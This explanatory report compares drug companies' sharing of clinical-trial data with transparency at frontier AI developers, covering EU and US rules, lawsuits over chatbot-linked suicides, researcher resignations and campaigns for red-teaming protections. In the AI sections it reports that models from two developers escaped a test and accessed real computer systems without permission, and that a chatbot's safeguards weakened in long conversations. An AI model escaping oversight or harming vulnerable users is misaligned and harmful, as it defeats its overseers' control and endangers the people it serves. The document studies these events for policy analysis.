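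However, most of that benefit goes to researchers and patients. Strom had told Tolvin that companies hoped outside analyses would make their results more credible and might reveal new uses for their products. Sharing only makes results more credible to people who notice it, and two years later Strom's panel found that the public and the press had shown little interest in the site. So any gain in trust was probably among people who already followed the subject, such as researchers, editors and regulators. GSK's response to the reanalysis of Study 329 shows how a company could use its record on sharing with that audience.

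The trade associations gained a useful argument. When the FDA proposed in 2013 to release data itself, PhRMA objected and pointed out that its members had already adopted their own principles, according to So and Knoppers. The FDA did not go ahead, but it faced other objections too, so the principles may not have been decisive.

### Was the promise cheap?

Sharing turned out to be a small burden, but GSK could not have known that in October 2012. The best guide at the time was the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which was releasing hundreds of thousands of pages of clinical study reports (CSRs), often to competitors. A cautious executive would have expected heavy demand and some unfriendly applicants. The small burden is therefore a poor explanation of why GSK went first.

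Low risk is a better explanation of why others followed. Neither GSK's portal nor Medtronic's data at Yale had attracted many requests by early 2014, so a company deciding whether to join the portal could expect few. It could limit its risk further by writing a policy that excluded recent trials, unapproved medicines and data that were hard to anonymise. A company needed little conviction to join on those terms, though it might have had some.

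GSK's handling of Study 329 is harder to explain as convenience, because the company gave the records of its most notorious trial to people who had worked against it in court. But by then it had already faced the consequences of the scandal. A request for the records of a profitable new drug would be a much harder test of a company's commitment, and those were the records the eligibility rules most often excluded.

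## Did a legal duty to share patient-level data follow?

For the most part, no legal duty to share patient-level data followed. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) was preparing a rule when drug companies made their offers. Its draft of June 2013 would have let researchers request patient-level data, but the policy it adopted in October 2014 postponed that part, and more than ten years later the agency had still not put it into effect. A separate EU law will require companies to make trial data available from March 2031.

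### What the EMA adopted in 2014

Policy 0070 has two phases. In phase 1, the EMA publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when seeking approval for a medicine, starting with applications from January 2015. EMA's *European Medicines Agency policy on publication of clinical data* (2019), a revision that changed little except the governing law and the court for disputes, lists the contents of these reports as the company's overviews and summaries of the evidence, the clinical study reports (CSRs), and three appendices containing the protocol, a blank case report form and the statistical methods. The published reports omit the appendices that list individual patients.

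Anyone who registers can read the reports on screen, and people who prove their identity can download them for non-commercial research. Nobody may use them to get a drug approved anywhere in the world. The EMA publishes the reports even if it rejected the medicine or the company withdrew its application, although EFPIA had opposed this. The agency also kept its view that clinical data is generally not commercially confidential. But companies can propose blacking out passages that would help competitors, such as details of laboratory tests the company invented or early hints of another use for the drug.

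The policy set no date for phase 2, which would cover patient-level data. The EMA first had to settle how companies would submit the data for its own scientific reviews, and how outsiders could use it without identifying patients. It also said it would not ask companies for patient-level data "for the sole purpose of publication". This was a large concession, because the EMA could not then start phase 2 until it wanted the electronic datasets for its own work.

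EMA (2024) wrote in October that phase 2 "has not entered into force" and that the agency would consider it only later. In its July 2025 guidance, the agency still explained how companies should remove patient listings from reports before publication.

Outsiders do have one legal route to some patient-level data: they can ask the EMA for the patient listings in the appendices to clinical study reports. The EMA regularly releases these listings once they have been anonymised. But they come as PDF files rather than usable datasets, and the agency has the duty to release them, not the company.

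### How phase 1 stopped and restarted

The EMA published its first reports in October 2016. Over the following year it released 54 sets of documents on 50 medicines, according to EMA's *Clinical data publication*.

Britain's vote to leave the EU then forced the agency to move from London to Amsterdam, and many of its staff did not want to go. EMA's *European Medicines Agency Brexit Preparedness Business Continuity Plan* (2017) ranked the agency's activities so that it could drop the less important ones. The plan put answering requests for documents in the highest category, because the law required it, and made publishing clinical data a "lower medium priority".

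The EMA started no new publication procedures after July 2018 because it expected to lose more staff than it had first thought, according to Allen & Overy's *European Medicines Agency suspends clinical data publication*. Pink Sheet's *EMA To Discuss Reactivating Landmark Clinical Trials Transparency Policy* reported a spokesperson as saying that the agency would work on a plan to restart in the second half of 2019. The agency resumed publication in 2020, but only for COVID-19 products, and published nothing else new under the policy until it relaunched the policy in September 2023. The EMA could suspend publication much more easily under its own policy than it could have under a legal duty.

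The relaunch has caused some confusion, because the EMA calls its stages "Step 1" and "Step 2". Step 2 is an expansion of phase 1 and has nothing to do with phase 2:

| EMA's term | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Clinical reports | First published in October 2016, suspended in 2018 |
| Step 1 of the relaunch | Clinical reports on medicines with new active substances | Since September 2023 |
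| Step 2 of the relaunch | Clinical reports on nearly all new medicines, and on major new uses and new forms of existing ones | Since May 2025 |
| Phase 2 | Patient-level data | Not in force |

EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP)* (2025) explains that Step 2 leaves out generic drugs and close copies of biological medicines. The suspension left a backlog of more than 1,800 procedures. In *Legacy procedures*, Fernández López (2024) presented the agency's proposal to publish the reports from these procedures only on request, because working through them in order would take too many staff. For the medicines in the backlog, outsiders would largely have to rely again on the request system the EMA introduced in 2010.

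### The 2020 rulings and the American rules

The EU's Court of Justice strengthened the EMA's position on reports in January 2020, when it dismissed appeals by two companies that had tried to stop the agency from releasing documents on request. The documents were PTC Therapeutics' CSR on a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and MSD Animal Health's toxicology reports on a flea and tick treatment for dogs. Both companies argued that the EMA should presume such reports to be confidential as a whole. The court's adviser, Advocate General Gerard Hogan, had agreed with them the previous September. But the judges held that the EMA could examine each document individually, and that a company had to explain how releasing particular passages would harm it.

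These rulings made it harder for companies to block the release of a report, but they did not require companies to hand over anything the EMA didn't already have.

The United States tightened its rules but did not extend them to patient-level data. Regulations issued in 2016 and effective from January 2017 required companies to post summary results for drugs that had never won approval, along with full protocols and statistical plans. In January 2018 the FDA began a pilot to publish parts of the CSRs on newly approved drugs, with the companies' consent. Only Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen took part, with a prostate cancer drug, and the FDA ended the pilot in 2020. The low turnout is some evidence that companies tend to decline voluntary requests for data, even from their regulator.

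### What companies must share from 2031

The duty that companies do face comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which creates the European Health Data Space. The regulation requires organisations that hold health data to supply it for research and certain other purposes when a public body approves a request. It covers 17 categories of data, including clinical trial data. Most of the rules on such reuse apply from March 2029, but the duty to supply trial data starts on 26 March 2031.

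The duty covers only trials that are subject to the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation and have ended. The regulation has applied since January 2022 and mainly covers trials conducted in the EU. The duty therefore appears to exclude trials that finished under the older rules, including those behind the Paxil, Avandia and Tamiflu disputes, and most trials that companies run entirely outside the EU. It would also exclude cancer trials whose patients are still in follow-up. Unlike the 2013 industry principles, however, the law has no general exemption for medicines that regulators have not approved.

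A request will go through these stages:

1. The applicant tells a health data access body, a public body that each member state must designate, what data it wants and why.
2. The body has three months to decide, and can take three more. It checks that the purpose is on the law's list, that the data is necessary and that the applicant is qualified.
3. The company has three months to hand over the data, which the body can extend by another three.
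4. The body normally has two months to put the data in a secure workspace. Users can take away results but not individual patients' records.
5. The user must make the results public within 18 months of finishing the analysis.

That totals eight months before a researcher sees any data, or 14 with both extensions. Yale aims for about two months. The law doesn't change voluntary sharing, so researchers may well prefer the companies' platforms for any trial available both ways.

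Companies lose the final say over requests for their data. A member state can designate an organisation as a "trusted" holder, which assesses applications for its own data and proposes a decision, but the public body does not have to follow the proposal. Public bodies must publish their refusals and the reasons for them.

Competitors can apply too, since the permitted purposes include research to develop new products, whereas Yale does not allow commercial use. Companies will therefore depend heavily on the law's protection of trade secrets. A company must identify which parts of a dataset are secret and justify the claim. The public body then decides how to protect those parts, for example by requiring a contract between the company and the user or hiding some of the data. If a serious risk remains, it must refuse access to those parts. Either side can complain about the outcome. How much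 researchers gain from the law will depend largely on how readily these bodies accept companies' claims, which has not yet been tested.

The penalties are much heavier than anything in the voluntary schemes. A company that fails in its duties can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €800 million. The bodies can also charge a company for each day it deliberately withholds data. The American rule on summary results had shown, however, that fines don't matter unless someone imposes them.

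Patients can opt out of having their data reused. This could make published results harder to check, because reanalysing a trial without a few of its patients may produce a different result. The problem may be small in practice, since a company that no longer needs to identify its participants does not have to collect identifying details just to honour an opt-out.

Several other EU reforms could affect the duty before it applies. Inside Privacy's *EU Biotech Act suggests clarifying data protection rules for clinical trials* reports that in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would broadly revise the Clinical Trials Regulation and align it better with privacy law. National governments were still discussing the changes in July 2026. Arnold & Porter's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes another proposal, the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the EU's main privacy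 law. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, warned that new definitions of personal data and scientific research could disrupt the Health Data Space. The EU has also overhauled its general law on medicines. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) reports that the new regulation enters into force on 23 December 2026 and that most provisions apply from December 2028.

### Did the companies' platforms delay the rule?

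The timing suggests that voluntary sharing may have made it easier for the EMA to postpone phase 2 of its policy, which covered patient-level data. In the 16 months between the agency's draft and final policies, the trade associations issued their principles, several companies opened platforms for sharing the same kind of data, and the agency postponed phase 2. By October 2014, an official who wanted the postponement could have pointed out that researchers could already apply for data through those platforms.

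But the policy does not give the platforms as a reason for the delay, and there are at least four other explanations.

The EMA itself stressed **privacy law** as the reason. It worried that new methods of linking databases would let people identify patients, and it wanted to prevent this while still allowing research. The concern was real, but companies were already addressing it with secure workspaces, which the Health Data Space will also use. Privacy explains the EMA's caution in 2014 better than it explains ten years without a system.

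Lawsuits by AbbVie and InterMune made the EMA cautious in 2013. But AbbVie withdrew its case in April 2014, before the EMA adopted the policy, and the EMA won in court in 2020. If fear of the courts had been the main obstacle, we would expect some progress on phase 2 of the policy after the 2020 win.

The EMA did not routinely receive electronic datasets, and it had no staff to spare for preparing them. It fell 1,800 procedures behind on reports, which were less difficult to prepare. Citeline's *EMA To See If Reviewing Patient-Level Data Can Speed Up Drug Evaluations* notes that the agency was legally entitled to ask for the datasets. But *Submission of individual patient data from clinical trials* (Psarelli, 2023) reports that it was still running a pilot in 2023 to learn whether they would help its reviews.

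The move to Amsterdam explains much of the time lost after 2017, but it cannot explain the original postponement, which came before the British referendum of June 2016.

The workload explanation seems strongest for Europe, especially combined with the EMA's promise not to collect data just to publish it. It does not explain what happened in the United States, where the FDA already had companies' raw data. When the agency proposed releasing some of that data in 2013, PhRMA opposed the proposal and cited its members' voluntary commitments. The evidence that companies used their promises to resist a rule is therefore more direct for the United States than for phase 2 in Europe.

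The platforms probably made it easier for the EMA to wait, but the agency might well have waited without them. Its management board's records from 2014, and its correspondence with EFPIA between the draft and the final policy, could help settle this. The case for pre-emption would be much stronger if officials cited the platforms when they decided to split the policy in two, and weak if they discussed only privacy and staffing. If the agency starts routinely collecting datasets for its own reviews and still does not start phase 2, workload would no longer be a good excuse for the delay.

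## Have AI developers faced comparable scandals and campaigns?

The Paxil scandal hurt GSK so badly because the company held evidence that the drug had failed in adolescents, outsiders obtained that evidence, and prosecutors made the company pay. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have faced lawsuits, resignations and open letters since 2024, but no court or regulator is known to have penalised one of them for withholding safety findings. The closest parallels are lawsuits over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots.

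### The lawsuits over users' deaths

The first prominent case concerned a smaller company, Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In January 2026 it agreed to settle with her and several other families, before any court had ruled on what it knew. Garcia's main evidence was her son's own conversations with the chatbots, so the harm was never hidden the way GSK's failed trials were.

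The case against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, comes closer to alleging concealment. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died at 16. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch its GPT-4o model a day before a Google event. It also alleges that OpenAI had told ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, then replaced this rule with an instruction to stay in the conversation.

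The most important allegation for this comparison is about test results. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published a safety report that included scores for an older model, GPT-4o. That model had a perfect score when testers made a single request for self-harm instructions, but its score fell to 73.5% in conversations with several turns, which are much closer to how Adam used it. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

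The Raines' lawyers argue that OpenAI had therefore been hiding a known flaw, but they leave open whether the company found it before launching GPT-4o or in the months after. If OpenAI knew before the launch, the case would resemble Merck's handling of the deaths in its Vioxx trials. If it learned later, the question is how quickly it should have warned people. The published evidence doesn't settle the timing. Both of the lawyers' best documents came from OpenAI itself, whereas GSK's memo became public only through a leak.

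OpenAI denies responsibility. DW reports that a spokesperson expressed condolences and said that ChatGPT is supposed to direct people in distress to crisis hotlines. In its formal answer to the Raines in November 2025, the company said that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help. In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

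By June 2026, a California court was handling 12 such cases against OpenAI together, five of them over deaths, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Four more followed in October. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

These cases could still produce a scandal like the medical ones. Lawsuits uncovered Merck's internal analyses of Vioxx, and the families' lawyers can likewise ask for OpenAI's internal test results. If an email showed that staff had measured the weakness before launch and that managers had decided not to disclose it, the cases would be much more like the medical scandals.

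Unlike Paxil's patients, the families may have a complete record of what the product did, stored on the user's phone or computer. But like patients in a drug trial, they can't see the pattern across everyone else, so they don't know how common such conversations are. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Only OpenAI has the records to check the figure, or to work out how often the chatbot made things worse.

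### Eight attorneys general and a familiar legal theory

New York's attorney general sued GSK for deception in 2004, because no law then required the company to publish its trials. American states are now taking a similar approach against OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and its attorney general attributes OpenAI's success to a "web of deceit". Eight more states filed coordinated suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

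*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. The states point to dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and safeguards that users can easily bypass. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

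Some of the states' evidence concerns broken promises. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control very advanced AI. The team received only 1% to 2%, according to a *New Yorker* investigation summarised by Tech Brew. If that is right, OpenAI misled people about how hard it was working on safety. That is a serious charge, but it differs from hiding a result that showed its product was dangerous.

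The states also rely on OpenAI's admissions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had escaped from a test and got into real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Iowa's suit includes a separate claim over how OpenAI tests such autonomous systems.

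If candid reports mainly supply material for lawsuits, a company's lawyers will advise it to publish less. GSK had the same problem with its register after the Avandia analysis, but its settlement with New York required it to keep posting results. OpenAI could much more easily stop publishing some of its unflattering results.

The register that GSK's settlement required proved far more important than the money. Similarly, a settlement with the states that required OpenAI to publish all its safety tests, including those it would prefer to keep private, could do more for outside researchers than a large fine.

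### What the departing researchers said

Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also said that people inside the companies could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Anthropic did not immediately answer the Associated Press, but Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), wrote publicly the next day that "Jacob is correct here." Hubinger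 put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence.

In this case, an employee openly stated the worst possible risk and kept his job. A senior GSK scientist would probably not have said anything like this about Paxil in 2001. Drug companies' scandals depended on the gap between what the companies knew and what they told doctors.

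David Robinson left OpenAI soon afterwards. He had helped write its framework for managing severe risks and had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, so he was well placed to know about any missing results. He said the company released systems first and strengthened the safeguards when problems appeared, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He wanted precautions closer to those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI replied that it held models back when it needed to and did not let them become more capable than it could safely manage. Robinson's complaint was about culture, and Reuters does not report him accusing the company of suppressing a finding.

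A less prominent episode that autumn may be comparable. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and said they had mishandled sensitive information. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology publication, also quotes Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July. He accepted that safety researchers should not be free to disclose every technical secret, but argued that whether the dismissals were justified depended heavily on the kind of information involved. He is right, because it could have been commercial plans or evidence of danger, and OpenAI's statement does not make clear which.

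In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that people leaving OpenAI had to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreements also forbade them to mention that the agreements existed. Longterm Wiki's *Reporting on OpenAI Superalignment team departures, May-July 2024* places her reporting amid a series of departures from the company's safety team. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised, and OpenAI released former staff from the restrictions.

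Of all the AI cases, this one most resembled Paxil in how it came to light. OpenAI had concealed something, a reporter obtained the documents, and the company gave way within days. But it had hidden a contract rather than a safety result, and it backed down because of embarrassment and anger among its staff, before any court was involved.

### Companies that publish bad news themselves

AI developers sometimes publish unflattering results before a court orders them to. OpenAI released GPT-4o's low score 19 days before the Raines sued. On the day of the lawsuit, it published a blog post, which Edelson PC quotes, that gave an example of how its safeguards could fail. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages it might give an answer that broke OpenAI's own rules. The post may have been a response to the lawsuit, but the score is less likely to have been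 one.

OpenAI and Anthropic themselves also announced that their models had escaped from testing, whereas GSK posted its Paxil results only after New York sued. AI developers may publish such results partly because their researchers come from a culture that rewards publication, and partly because warnings about powerful AI can work as advertising. The Associated Press notes that sceptics have long suspected the advertising motive, which Coxon denied having.

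Still, publishing some bad results does not show that a company publishes all of them. AI safety tests have no equivalent of the trial registers, so an outsider who reads a safety report can't tell which tests the company ran and left out, or whether it chose the version that gave the better score. GPT-4o's perfect score was accurate but misleading for anyone who talked to the model for hours.

AI developers today may therefore be best compared with drug companies before those registers opened. They look much more open than those companies did, but the published antidepressant studies also looked fine until Turner and his colleagues could count the unpublished ones.

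### Is there an AllTrials for AI?

AllTrials had a short list of demands about documents that already existed. The AI campaigns closest to it ask for several different things:

| Campaign | What it asked for | Who backed it |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter on a safe harbour, March 2024 | Protection from lawsuits and account bans for good-faith safety research | More than 100 researchers, lawyers and journalists at launch, and over 300 later |
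| "Right to warn" letter, June 2024 | An end to agreements that stop staff criticising a company over risks, and an anonymous way to raise concerns | 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Proposal on reporting flaws, March 2025 | Standard reports, company programmes to receive them, and a way to pass them on to other developers | More than 30 specialists in AI, security and law |
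| Letter to Google DeepMind, August 2025 | Safety reports published when a model is released | 60 British parliamentarians |

The letter on a **safe harbour** accompanied a paper by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Anyone can do some of this with a public chatbot, which makes AI easier to study from outside than a drug trial. But companies' terms of service forbid many of the methods researchers need. Midjourney had suspended an artist who showed that its image generator could reproduce frames from films.

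The campaigners therefore asked companies for two protections. The legal protection was a promise not to sue researchers who followed accepted rules on disclosing weaknesses. The technical protection was that companies would not suspend these researchers' accounts, and independent reviewers could help decide who qualified. These reviewers would be similar to the review panels for trial data, and they raise the same question of whether the company or someone else should choose them.

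The letter went to companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and Midjourney. Some developers responded to this kind of pressure by offering more limited arrangements. In August 2024, for example, Anthropic invited selected testers to look for methods that defeated its safeguards across many subjects, and offered up to $15,000 for each method. Researchers in such a program get permission and money, but the company chooses who takes part and what they study. Drug companies similarly preferred to choose which applicants could see patient-level data rather than publish their clinical study reports (CSRs).

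A year later, many of the same people were still asking for legal protection in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), so the letter had evidently not won it across the industry. They also pointed out that a trick that defeats one company's model often works on others, but a researcher who discovers one has no standard way to tell every company affected. They proposed a common form for reporting flaws and a central body to pass the reports on.

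The parliamentarians' letter most resembles AllTrials, because it demanded a particular document by a particular time. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, organised the letter. Google had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to report publicly on the risks of its models, but it made Gemini 2.5 Pro widely available in March 2025 and published the first safety information weeks later. Google replied to the letter that it was keeping its commitments.

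Rankings put some pressure on companies too. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, including the training data and the tests. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when the researchers asked companies to submit information, and fell to about 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to a revised set of questions. Low scores don't seem to have hurt the companies much, and the index measures disclosure in general rather than the release of any one type of record.

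Campaigns to stop AI development attract far more support than any of these. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree it can be safe. People who think a technology could kill everyone will naturally see better safety reports as a small gain, so the narrower cause of disclosure has no large movement like AllTrials behind it.

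The AI campaigners have mostly borrowed from fields other than medicine. The 2024 letter warned companies not to repeat the mistakes of social media platforms that had shut researchers out, and the 2025 proposal copied arrangements from software security. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, did draw on medicine in *Safe before sale* (2023), which discussed how the US drug regulator, the FDA, examines products before they reach the market. That comparison supports giving a public agency more power, but it does little to explain why a company might share its records voluntarily.

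### Who could refuse to cooperate?

AI has no close equivalent to the power that medical journals had over drug companies. Developers can publish safety reports on their own websites, and customers judge a model mostly by using it. A conference that rejected papers from companies with poor disclosure would annoy the companies' researchers but hardly affect sales.

Journals have some influence when a developer wants scientific recognition. The Chinese company DeepSeek submitted a paper on its R1 model to *Nature*, which published it in September 2025 after reviewers got the company to add details about its data and safety. *Nature* had less success at first with Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules. The journal published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 without the program's code, and the company released the code six months later, after scientists protested.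 Both developers wanted something from scientists, which is rarely true of companies selling chatbots.

Drug companies also owed something to their trial volunteers, as Joanne Waldstreicher of Johnson & Johnson argued. ChatGPT's users have a weaker claim, because they receive a service in return and most did not volunteer for research. Their conversations are also very private, so many might prefer that nobody shared them.

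**Investors** have more power, although they don't all want caution. The Raines are suing unnamed OpenAI investors as well as the company, alleging that the investors pushed for an early launch of GPT-4o. But in September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A listed company must tell shareholders about important risks, and they can sue if it misleads them. Once listed, a developer that hid a serious safety finding would risk such a lawsuit even if no AI law required it to publish the finding. This threat is useful but far from sufficient, because drug companies were already listed when they hid their trials.

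**Large customers** could demand full test results before signing a contract. Governments didn't do this when they bought Tamiflu, even though they couldn't observe its benefits for themselves. Banks and hospitals can try an AI model before buying it, so they may feel even less need to see the developer's records. But a short trial would miss rare, serious failures.

Insurers might indirectly push AI developers to share more data. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. So far insurers seem more inclined to avoid the risk than to ask for the data that would let them price it. But if businesses can't insure their use of AI, they will have a strong reason to ask developers for better evidence.

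**Staff** are probably the strongest of these groups, because developers compete fiercely for a small number of skilled researchers. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive for not being "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff were able to reverse the board's decision, but they did not use that power to demand more openness.

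Since then, people worried about safety have mostly left individually or in small groups. At least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February 2026, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). These departures attract attention, but they remove the people most likely to object the next time. A collective threat to leave unless the company published its safety tests would be much harder to ignore. The difficulty, as Coxon described, is that each researcher who stays can believe that a less careful company would benefit from a walkout.

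## Does the law press AI developers as it pressed drug companies?

Since 2024 the European Union and several American states have passed laws on frontier AI, but none gives independent researchers a right to study a model. The laws mostly require developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents, and a few let officials or auditors investigate further. Drug companies faced a different threat in 2012, because the European Medicines Agency (EMA) already held their clinical study reports (CSRs) and could publish them without the companies' consent.

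### Who would see what

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What a developer opens | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Technical documents and, on demand, the model | EU officials and experts they appoint |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, since 2025 | The model, for safety tests | Outside evaluators |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework and model reports; incident reports | The public; state officials |
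| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Safety framework; incident reports | The public; state officials |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Its safety practices, once a year | An independent auditor |
| Revised FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act | Bills in Congress | Models, for evaluation | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Models, before internal or external use | Government evaluators |

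The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause harm on a large scale. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is in this group. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks and supply documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The office can evaluate a model itself if the documents don't show whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a serious risk. It can demand access to the source code and appoint outside experts. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The outside experts work for the Commission, however, so this power doesn't give university researchers access to models for their own studies.

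Developers can show that they comply with the law by signing a code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a developer must have qualified outside evaluators test its model for severe risks, unless it has looked for evaluators and found none. After release, it must give an "adequate" number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Neither duty applies if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the whole process.

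The access that evaluators get after a model's release is the closest equivalent in AI law to the controlled access that drug companies offered. Developers must publish the criteria by which they judge applicants. They may not sue evaluators or close their accounts for testing a model and publishing the findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as leaving users' private data alone. These protections provide much of the safe harbour that campaigners asked for in 2024. However, the developer writes the criteria and picks the evaluators, as GSK picked its panel, and the code gives rejected applicants no way to appeal.

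The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to obtain internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A national regulator first vets the researchers, who must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and study risks to society, such as the spread of illegal content. The regulator decides on each request, though a platform can ask for changes if release would endanger security or trade secrets. A chatbot's search function could fall under this law if the European Commission classed it as a very large search engine. But lawmakers designed the right for data about online services, not for experiments on an AI model.

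California's SB 53 relies mainly on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework. For each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, so a company that used none has to disclose that. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so California needn't rely on general laws against deception, as New York did with GSK. Developers send the state's emergency office incident reports and summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law exempts these documents from public records requests, so California will hold safety records that outsiders can't obtain, much as the EMA did until 2010.

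New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with California's 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

In Congress, the main disagreement is over who should test AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would leave testing to independent organisations. The MONITOR Act would also require official approval before a release, which Hashim and colleagues think would put the Trump administration's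 current practice into law. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026, by contrast, would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into effect, and by then developers could have replaced the models it was written for.

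As Hashim and colleagues describe them, these bills provide access for officials and approved evaluators, but not for researchers pursuing their own questions. It may be too early to expect wider access. Drug regulators had examined companies' data for decades before outsiders got any, and the outsiders wanted it partly because they doubted the regulators' conclusions. Officials have so far reached few conclusions about AI that outsiders could doubt.

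### A voluntary accord on audits

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, signed a safety accord with President Trump. It says each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor, and set up an independent board committee to receive the reports (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

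The accord had no deadlines at first. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They report to the company's own directors, so the public may learn little even from a good audit.

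The timing is consistent with the companies trying to pre-empt legislation. The FRONTIER Act proposed compulsory independent audits in July, and two months later the companies promised audits by auditors they would hire themselves. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation and notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump argued that the models were hard for outsiders to get into because they are "very complex".

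But the case is weaker than the one against the drug industry's associations. In 2013 they described their principles as an alternative to the EMA's plan, and PhRMA's president said a law would be unnecessary. The companies that signed the AI accord accepted in it that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start.

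The companies also had little to fear from the administration that arranged the accord. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to stifle the technology's growth. The threat of regulation came from Congress and the states, and the companies had other reasons to sign. Three of them had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, so all six had an interest in looking careful. Signing also required little change because, as Rugaber and colleagues point out, the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to.

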